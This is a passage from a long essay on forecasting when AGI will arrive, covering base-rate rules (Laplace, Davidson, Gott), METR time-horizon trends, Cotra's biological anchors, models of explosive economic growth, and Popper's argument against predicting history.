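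The newest answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll by the website Cybernews that October, in which 22.3% of 103 researchers thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample was small, and the definition required only the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Even so, 52.4% of them thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and researchers have the most trouble forecasting when such breakthroughs will happen.

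## Forecasts from base rates alone

AI researchers' answers depend heavily on how a survey words its questions, so some forecasters try to forecast without expert opinion. They start from the fact that researchers have been trying to build AGI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and haven't yet succeeded. From this they can calculate a probability of AGI by 2126, but the result depends mainly on how hard they think such inventions usually are.

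### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. A 100% success rate over three days is too little evidence for certainty. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the probability of another is then (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). This is the success rate after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

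For AGI, every year so far counts as a failure. After n failed years, Laplace's rule gives the chance of success in the next year as

1 ÷ (n + 2)

Counting each year without AGI as a failure gives 70 failures from 1956 to 2026, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 72. That yearly chance falls with each further failure, but the cumulative probability of AGI by 2126 is still 58%.

If applied in 1956, before any failures, the rule gives even odds of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Those odds are too high for almost any ambitious research project. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, since it falls to 83% if each attempt lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month. The excessive optimism about 1956 carries over to the present because the rule's only source of doubt is past failures, while a sensible forecaster would have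 had doubts before anyone tried.

### A lower chance at the start

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, which is the chance of success on the first attempt. Let a be 1 divided by that probability. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

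1 ÷ (a + n)

and the chance of no success in any of the next m years is

(a + n − 1) ÷ (a + n + m − 1)

Multiplying the chances of failure year by year turns the first formula into the second. The chance of failure is (a + n − 1) ÷ (a + n) in the next year and (a + n) ÷ (a + n + 1) in the year after. Everything cancels except the top of the first fraction and the bottom of the last. Laplace's rule is the special case where a is 2.

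Choosing a also means giving even odds, before anyone starts, that success will take no more than a − 1 years. A forecaster who chooses a = 300 would therefore have given even odds in 1956 that AGI would arrive by 2255.

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four reference classes. He considers the most relevant class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list omits failures, he cautiously gives a field like AI a 25% chance of success in its first century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1 in 300.

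Inventions that transformed work and society are much rarer. He counts two in history and infers an upper limit of 1 in 130 a year. Famous mathematical conjectures have the best data. Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He uses the fourth class, technologies that scientists are trying to build now, as a check. If every such project had a high chance of success, we would expect an implausible number of great inventions each decade, so he sets a limit of about 1 in 100. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate.

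### The calculation for 2126

With 70 failed years behind and a hundred to come, the formulas give these results:

| a | Chance in the first year, 1956 | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance of AGI by 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 72 | 58% |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 37% |
| 300 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 9% |

The forecasts in all four rows apply only if AGI has not arrived yet. Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human. Anyone who thinks GPT-6 Astra meets that definition would consider these forecasts out of date.

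The table also shows that seventy years of failure matter little to someone who expected a long wait. They cut the yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72 for Laplace, but only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,070 for the most sceptical forecaster. These failures, which people often cite to argue that AGI must be far away, refute extreme optimism but can't by themselves bring the century figure down to 9%. To reach 9%, a forecaster must have believed before 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years.

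A constant chance of 1 in 300 a year would give 28% over a century. The figure in the table is lower, at 21%, because each failure is a sign that the task is harder than it seemed. Davidson also thinks each failure could plausibly count double, which would reduce the 21% to about 17%.

### Counting research and computation instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. In another version, Davidson counts a trial each time the total number of years worked by AI researchers grows by 1%. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how much work AGI requires. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years then adds as many trials as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

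He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, gets the same forecast as before. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, judging by published papers, so each year of it counted as roughly two and a half years in an average field. This raises his central forecast for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

Over a century, the change makes little difference. The additional trials since 1956 all failed, which lowers the chance of success for each new one. The number of researchers also can't keep growing by 11% a year, since after a century there would be about 34,000 times as many. If growth drops to 4.3% after 2036, as Davidson assumes, the formula gives about 22% by 2126, compared with 21% when the trials are calendar years.

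The third version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system as a trial. Davidson treats one doubling of total research as worth about five doublings of computation. Over seven years in which total research roughly doubled, better algorithms cut the computation needed for an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Computing was getting cheaper and developers were spending more on it, so he expected many trials by 2036. His central forecast for that year rises to 15%, partly because he also uses estimates of how much computation AGI needs.

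Davidson combines the three versions by giving each an initial weight of 30% and putting the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduces the weight of any version that gave a high probability of AGI by 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. More sceptical inputs give 1% and 5%, and more optimistic ones give 18% and 35%. He set the weights by intuition and expects others to get different answers.

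### Gott's rule

A rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993 infers how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted already. It treats the present as a random moment in the thing's whole life. Applied to the wait for AGI, this means the wait is as likely to be in its first tenth as in its last. If the wait has already lasted n years, it will continue for more than m further years only if less than n ÷ (n + m) of it has passed. The chance of that is

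n ÷ (n + m)

With n at 70 and m at 100, Gott's formula gives a 41.2% chance that the wait for AGI continues past 2126, and so a 58.8% chance that AGI arrives by then. Laplace's rule gives 58.5%. The agreement doesn't make either figure more credible, because Laplace's rule approaches Gott's formula as one divides the years into ever shorter trials.

Both rules therefore have the same flaw, which Davidson illustrates with a new building that has stood for a month. Nobody would expect it to stand for only about another month, because people know that buildings usually last much longer. The rules become more reliable once something has gone on far longer than anyone expected. Seventy years without AGI would surprise someone who had expected it within a decade, but not someone who had expected it to take three centuries.

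The present may not be a random moment either. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post of Davidson's introduction, argued that the number of people asking when AGI will arrive is probably highest shortly before it does. If that number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling, which would make an early date more likely. But if the number levels off long before AGI arrives, most people who ask will do so during the plateau and could still have a long wait ahead.

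### The reference class and the start date

Every event belongs to many reference classes, and past frequencies don't determine which one a forecaster should use. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested other classes for AGI, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time from the first idea of a technology to a working version. For flight, that period runs from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson didn't calculate what these classes would imply, but counting from the ancient Greeks would presumably give a much lower first-trial probability.

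Estimates based on the same reference class can still differ widely. From ambitious scientific projects alone, Davidson derives a lower limit of 1 in 3,000 and an optimistic estimate of 1 in 50. In the calculation for 2126, these give 3% and 46%.

Much of this range comes from uncertainty about how many projects failed. If the median of 75 years were typical of all ambitious projects, the chance of AGI by 2126 would be about 41%. If there were also one failed project for every project on the list, only a quarter of all the projects would have succeeded within 75 years, and the chance would fall to about 25%. Nobody has a complete list of the failures, so forecasters have to guess how many there were.

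The start date matters less if the first-trial probability is low. Davidson considers start dates from 1650, when philosophers were beginning to represent reasoning in symbols, to 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2126 is 13% if the count starts in 1650 and 24% if it starts in 2000. Under Laplace's rule, the chances are 21% and 79%.

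People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting those seven thousand years equally as failures would reduce the chance of AGI by 2126 to about 1%. But a year in the Bronze Age brought much less technical progress than a year does now. When Davidson weights past years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 amount to only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the chance of AGI by 2126 is about 15% or 16%.

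### What the method leaves out

One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of Davidson's report, said that no probability for a first trial could be sensible and called the whole approach useless. The formula does give AGI some chance of arriving in 1957, when nobody could have built it. But Davidson chooses the first-trial probability to give reasonable odds over the first fifty or hundred years, so the result doesn't depend on what happened in year one. He also tried a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. With the same odds for the first century, this model raised his central forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to between 5.4% and 6.9%.

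That model doesn't specify how many achievements are still missing, though the number matters a lot. Suppose that in 2020 AGI still required two unrelated breakthroughs, each with the probability that Laplace's rule gives after 64 years of failure. The chance of having both within sixteen years is 4%, compared with 20% if only one is missing. Over a century it is 37%, compared with 61%. Knowing what was missing could therefore improve a short-range forecast much more than one for a hundred years ahead.

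Davidson excludes all evidence about what AI systems can do. The years from 2020 to 2026 therefore count only as six more years without AGI and slightly lower the yearly chance, even though surveyed researchers moved their dates for human-level machines much earlier during that time. In 2021 he calculated that his 8% forecast for AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, partly because nearly a third of the period would be over.

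Davidson replies that the figure is a starting point, which other evidence should then move. His central forecast for 2100 is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance of agreement on AGI before 2100, or odds of 4 to 1. If we ignore the difference between the two questions, then by the rule for updating odds, moving from 20% to 80% requires evidence that is 16 times as probable if AGI arrives this century as it is if AGI doesn't. The abilities of current systems might be evidence that strong. Growth in research and computing power can't simply be counted as further evidence, because two of Davidson's three versions already include it.

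## Forecasts built on computing power and economic growth

Davidson's base rates leave out what AI systems can already do. The simplest way to use that evidence is to extrapolate a rising measure of ability. Over a century this gives absurd results, so forecasters who rely on trends need to explain what drives the trends and what could stop them. Most such explanations start from computing power or economic growth.

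### Why a trend can't simply be extended

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the trend that forecasters extend most often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. (This has nothing to do with the horizon of a forecast.) METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve along which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

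P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

The time horizon of the best models has doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In 2026 it reached "at least 16 hours", though measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

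If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would double 30 times in ten years, growing from 16 hours to about two million years of round-the-clock work. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 260 years in the same period. Over a century, the faster rate would produce 300 doublings and multiply the time horizon by a number with 91 digits.

Nobody can say what a two-million-year task would be. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, argues in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that time horizons may stop being a meaningful measure at far shorter lengths. Several people can share a month-long software project but not the work of fixing one failing test, where each step depends on the one before. A project that takes years is nearly always a collection of shorter ones. AI systems that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore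 manage projects of almost any size by dividing them up, and their measured time horizon would rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

Even extending the trend by a year is hard. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In February METR estimated the time horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her guess to more than 100. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

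The slope of the trend also depends on which tasks METR uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed the set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but the trend was steeper. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computation. A company that devotes 1% of its computation to reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold only twice before it reaches 100%. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole computation budget.

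Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extends a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days, and projects that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. It expresses little confidence in this projection, because growth in computing power would probably have slowed by then, while AI systems might be speeding up their own development. The trend is also based on software and research tasks, and METR has less robust data for other kinds of work, such as driving.

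### From the brain to a training budget

In 2020, Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of what drives AI progress. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, focuses on computation partly because many successful methods were decades old and worked well only once researchers had more computing power. Computation is also easy to count, in floating-point operations (FLOP), while good ideas have no standard unit.

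Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained such a model, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The answer depends on whether one person's upbringing or all of evolution counts as the training, so she used several estimates, called anchors.

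The lifetime anchor starts from the amount of computation one brain does between birth and the age of 32. The evolution anchor counts all the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons. To estimate this, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each computing on average as much as a nematode worm.

The other anchors use the brain's speed and then ask how much data a machine of that speed would need:

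training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs in one "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in a second (three or four words, for a reader). N is the number of examples it must learn from, which rises with the number of parameters, or adjustable values, it has. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A language model that predicts the next word gets this feedback within about a second, while a model learning to run a company might need years.

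Cotra considered the horizon length, H, the largest source of uncertainty and divided it into three ranges: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. For the genome anchor, she assumed a long horizon length and gave the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon length | 10^32 |
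| Genome | 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon length | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon length | 10^37 |
| Evolution | 10^41 |

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so even the lowest anchor required a hundred thousand times as much.

Cotra then gave the three neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65%, including 30% for the medium one. She gave the genome and evolution anchors 10% each. The lifetime anchor got only 5%, because engineers' first versions are usually less efficient than nature's and because existing systems were already close to that anchor without being transformative. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

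Cotra used the rest of the model to estimate when someone could afford the training. She assumed that the computation required would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, down to a limit that differed between anchors. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

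For each year, the model gives the probability that the required computation is affordable. The result was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Errors that move the median by decades have much less effect on the figure for 2100. Since Cotra reserved 10% for the failure of every anchor, faster trends could raise the 2100 figure from 78% to only about 90%, while slower ones could lower it by much more. The model also leaves out bans, catastrophes and completely new approaches to AI. Cotra thought it probably overestimated the chance of an early date, because of unforeseen obstacles, and underestimated the chance of a late one, because researchers would have time to find other routes. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she considered her own price forecasts pretty unreliable after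 2040, but the 2100 figure relies on them for another six decades.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 and her probability for 2050 to 60%, mainly because she no longer thought a system had to do nearly everything a remote worker does. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon do the rest. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

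### The input that failed

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares Cotra's inputs with what happened. He draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model that Davidson built on hers. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, which is impressive given how much companies have since spent on data centres. They did not account for training runs getting longer. Their serious mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200%. Over ten years, algorithms become 14 times as efficient at the assumed rate and 59,000 times as efficient at the actual rate.

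Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used for his base rates. That study implies a gain of about 68% a year, but she assumed slower progress because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at a transformative model. Later research found that the measured speed of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Image recognition was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements.

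A rough calculation shows how much the forecast date depends on the growth of effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Under Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, effective computation grows about 2.5-fold a year, whereas the recent figure that Crox took from Epoch AI is 10.7-fold. Going from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35, near the middle of Cotra's anchors, takes 31 years at the first rate and 12 at the second, so counting from 2020 the date moves from 2051 to 2032. This calculation ignores Cotra's limits on each trend and her faster growth before 2025, but its results are close to her median of 2052 and to the 2030 that Davidson's model gives with the new inputs.

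Alexander concludes that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late. He may be right, but so far events have tested only the forecast's growth rates. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody knows whether it would take 10^35 FLOP, and a forecaster who corrects the growth rates still has to guess that figure.

### Objections to the anchors

The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He doubted that the brain's computation reveals anything about what a machine needs, and he expected a change of approach that could not be modelled as a steady gain in efficiency. More money wouldn't have produced an aeroplane in 1900, because nobody yet knew how to build one. Alexander replies that no such change had occurred by 2026 and that progress had remained smooth and measurable. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, because if existing methods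 were going to take that long, researchers would find better ones first. This part of his argument is hard to dismiss over a century, because researchers in 2090 are unlikely to still depend on the methods of 2020, and an additional route to the same goal raises the chance that someone reaches it.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate model mainly restated one assumption, that Moore's law would continue and computation would keep getting cheaper. Cotra's numbers show how much the forecast depends on this assumption. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At that price, a trillion-dollar training run would provide 10^29 FLOP, enough to reach only the lifetime anchor's median. If computation became a million times cheaper, the same money would buy 10^35 FLOP, enough to reach every median in the table except those for evolution and the long horizon length,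 even with no improvement in algorithms.

Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails. That answer helps a forecast for the 2030s but not the forecast for 2100, which matters most if AGI turns out to be harder than Alexander expects.

The anchors' wide range is another problem. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that her estimates of the required computation span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that she spent most of her time on them and relatively little on the trends. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. A range of values would have given early dates more weight. The published version gave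 less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

Expert forecasters were not obviously better at predicting the inputs. Participants in the 2022 tournament named several things that might stop computing prices from falling, including rare materials and physical limits to computation. But *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* puts little weight on their price forecasts, because those for 2024 and 2030 already looked badly wrong.

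In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky called Cotra's forecast the most informative one he knew, but said its many assumptions made it less reliable. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to challenge the central assumptions of such models and compare the models' predictions with results, as climate modellers and economists do.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use METR's measurements of time horizons, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate the effective computation needed for an "automated coder", an AI that the leading AI company would find harder to give up than its human software engineers. This ties the model to evidence about real systems, but it also makes the model depend on what a time horizon of months or years would mean, the question Cotra raised.

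### Growth that speeds up as it goes

Computing power may help forecasters estimate when AI will gain a capability, but it doesn't describe how the world will change afterward. Some forecasters use economic growth for that, because small differences in the growth rate lead to enormous differences over a century. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 7 times as large after a hundred years, while one that grows by 30% a year is about 250 billion times as large.

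In exponential growth, the rate stays the same however large the economy gets. The alternative is growth whose rate rises with output:

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b)

Y is output, dY/dt is the speed at which it increases, and a and b are constants. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, a × Y^b. When b is zero, the rate is constant. When b is positive, each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a limited period. If today's growth rate is g, output becomes infinite after

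T = 1 ÷ (b × g) years

With g at 3% and b at 0.5, output takes about 20 years to double, then 14, then 10. Growth passes 30% a year around 2086, and output becomes infinite in 2093. No economy can be infinite, so the formula must fail before then, and it doesn't show what happens instead.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer argued that growth sped up for most of history because more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The cycle broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children, so rising output no longer led to more inventors.

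In 1960, before the break was visible in world figures, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended this kind of growth into the future. They calculated in *Science* that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Their formula had fitted centuries of data, but it failed within about a decade, as population growth peaked in the 1960s. Growth has since fallen below 1% a year, and the population is about 8 billion with the predicted date now weeks away.

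### Hanson, Roodman and Davidson

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, interpreted the history of growth as a series of jumps. In round figures, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. If another jump multiplied the growth rate by as much as the earlier ones did, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that growth this fast could begin within the next century. The evidence is weak because there have been only two such jumps.

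In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a continuous curve of accelerating growth, with random shocks, to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model's projections, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, and didn't expect output to actually become infinite.

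By 2019, the economy was already growing more slowly than the curve implied. With b at 0.5, reaching infinity in 2047 would require growth of about 7% in 2019, but actual growth was nearer 3%. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel also questioned the historical data. Estimates of ancient populations and output are largely guesswork, and he thought them too poor to show whether growth had accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution.

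Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) relies less on fitting curves. It asks whether growth could exceed 30% a year, which he defined as explosive, by 2100. Income per person in the leading economies has grown fairly steadily for about 150 years, and extending that record gives future growth of roughly 2% a year. Davidson argued that growth has been steady because greater wealth stopped leading to more people, who were the source of both labour and ideas. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, extra output could buy more AI systems, which would raise output further, as additional people once did.

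This argument holds even if individual machines are no cleverer than people. Twice as many workers with twice as many factories can make twice as much. If the additional workers also improve the technology, output more than doubles, which makes b positive. The cycle stalls if new ideas become harder to find too quickly for additional researchers to compensate. Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain.

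### Tasks that stay slow

Economists' main objection is that an economy can't grow faster than its slowest essential parts allow. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As machines make some goods cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on whatever remains expensive, so further progress in making the cheap goods adds less and less to growth. Farming, for example, became vastly more productive and shrank to a tiny part of rich economies.

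Suppose a product takes a hundred equally long steps, which have to happen one after another. If machines make a share s of them instantaneous, output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

In a process with 100 equal steps, automating half of them perfectly only doubles output. Automating 95 multiplies output by 20, and improving those 95 further cannot raise it. Over a century, a 20-fold increase is growth of about 3% a year, so the five remaining steps would keep growth ordinary even during a technological revolution.

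Believers in explosive growth can use the same formula to reply. If machines take over one more step each year, starting in 2026, output grows by only about 1% in the first year. The rate is still just 2% after fifty years, when half the steps are automatic, so economists measuring growth in 2076 would find no sign of the acceleration to come. Growth reaches 10% in 2116 and passes 30% a few years before 2126.

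William Nordhaus looked for early signs of runaway growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a paper he first circulated in 2015. He reasoned that such growth requires information technology to replace other inputs easily. If that were happening, productivity growth should be accelerating, and capital should be taking a rising share of income. Most of his tests found no such change. The measures that were moving in the predicted direction were moving too slowly for the acceleration to come before the end of this century.

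These tests are good evidence that computers had not started an explosion by the 2010s, but weaker evidence about 2126. Nordhaus's data predate the current AI systems, and in the hundred-step example, the tests would have come out negative for decades before growth took off. Because the tests can't detect an explosion until it is close, they can't support the forecast of one either, so its supporters have to rely on their argument about machines replacing people.

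The main dispute is therefore over how long the slow tasks last. Davidson examined this in a later report on "takeoff speeds", published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective computation to train as AI able to do 20% of them. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, closing that gap takes a little under four years. Davidson's median was three years, in a simulation that lets AI contribute to its own development. On that schedule, the last cognitive tasks hold growth back only briefly.

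Physical work and regulation could hold growth back for longer. Drug trials take years because bodies react slowly, factories need land and power, and a government can refuse permission to build. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive alone, but they listed physical bottlenecks and regulation among the open questions and thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

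Some economists' low estimates cover only AI's near-term effects. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably affect by the likely cost savings, and estimated that American productivity would rise by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. Repeating that gain every decade for a century would add less than 7%, but this assumes that AI gains no important new abilities in that time.

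### Models that join computing power to growth

In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI published GATE, a model that combines the two approaches. Investment buys computation, computation automates tasks, and the additional output pays for more investment. The model also includes the extra cost of expanding quickly, since building a chip factory in one year costs more than building it in five. Users can change the assumptions and see how growth responds, so GATE is more useful for comparing scenarios than for predicting a date.

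Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models the long-run outcome of automation. It assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work, and separates tasks that are essential to growth from those that are not. As computation expands, machines take over every essential task. People may keep some of the others, such as performing or providing hospitality, but these can't slow the economy down. After that, output grows in line with the supply of computation, so forecasting growth for 2126 again means forecasting how long that supply can keep expanding.

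## What can and cannot be known in advance

Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. The improvements came from ideas that researchers hadn't had yet, so better data on chip prices couldn't have prevented the error. AI in 2126 will depend on a hundred years of such ideas. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends on future knowledge.

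### Popper's argument

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) explains Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history. The argument has two premises: the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, as the discovery of antibiotics did, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. If both are true, no science of history can forecast societies as physics forecasts the motion of planets, and thinkers such as Marx, whom Popper called historicists, were wrong to look for one. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and couldn't have known how much farming would improve.

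Popper thought the second premise was almost self-evident. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes him as writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could fully describe a discovery of 2090 would already have made it. Popper also had a formal argument, which he credited partly to Alan Turing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, it holds that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. A powerful computer might still predict what a simpler one will do. But the civilisation of 2126 will include its own best forecasters and AI systems, so nobody inside it can predict it in this way.

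Popper accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain conditions will lead to certain developments. He also accepted that astronomers can predict eclipses outright, which he argued is possible because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because little disturbs its orbit. AI research, by contrast, depends on chip supplies, wars and investors' moods, its methods keep changing, and there is no earlier case to compare it with.

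### Foreseeing a solution without knowing it

A common reply to Popper is that people can sometimes foresee the general direction of knowledge without its details. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of television, which some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted without knowing how to build a set.

At Davidson's rate of 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians would solve about 45 of every 100 famous open conjectures over a century. A forecaster can estimate this without knowing any of the proofs, and can likewise give a probability that someone will build AGI without knowing how it will work.

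The reply has limits. People have also described perpetual-motion machines, so being able to describe an invention doesn't show that anyone can make it. The rate of 1 in 170 could also change, and AI systems that settle open problems may already be changing it.

Mises Wire instead objects that Popper's second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people don't yet know, then nobody knows it now, but that doesn't prove people will discover anything new. This is a fair criticism of Popper's claim to have a logical proof, but it makes little practical difference, because even Mises Wire considers it likely that things nobody knows today will influence history.

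In his talk *Popper vs macrohistory*, given to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) considered which kinds of prediction remain possible, where Popper's critique "overshoots its goal", and in what sense evidence could refute claims about the long-run future. Some such claims can be refuted, as von Foerster's formula was by population figures.

In a further reply, Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that forecasting AI differs only in degree from forecasting the climate. Scientists forecast temperatures in 2100 even though these depend on future inventions in energy. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* answers that climate forecasts use physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, whereas AI forecasts use trends, which eventually stop.

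Climate scientists can use physics to predict how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but not how much people will emit. They therefore publish several forecasts, each for a different path of emissions. AI forecasters can also work from several paths of investment in computing, but they have no physical law for predicting what abilities a given amount of computation will produce, so their conditional forecasts are weaker.

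### Small differences that compound

Even without new discoveries, small errors about the present can ruin a long forecast. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz re-ran a computer weather simulation from a printout in which 0.506127 was rounded to 0.506. The new run soon diverged completely from the old one.

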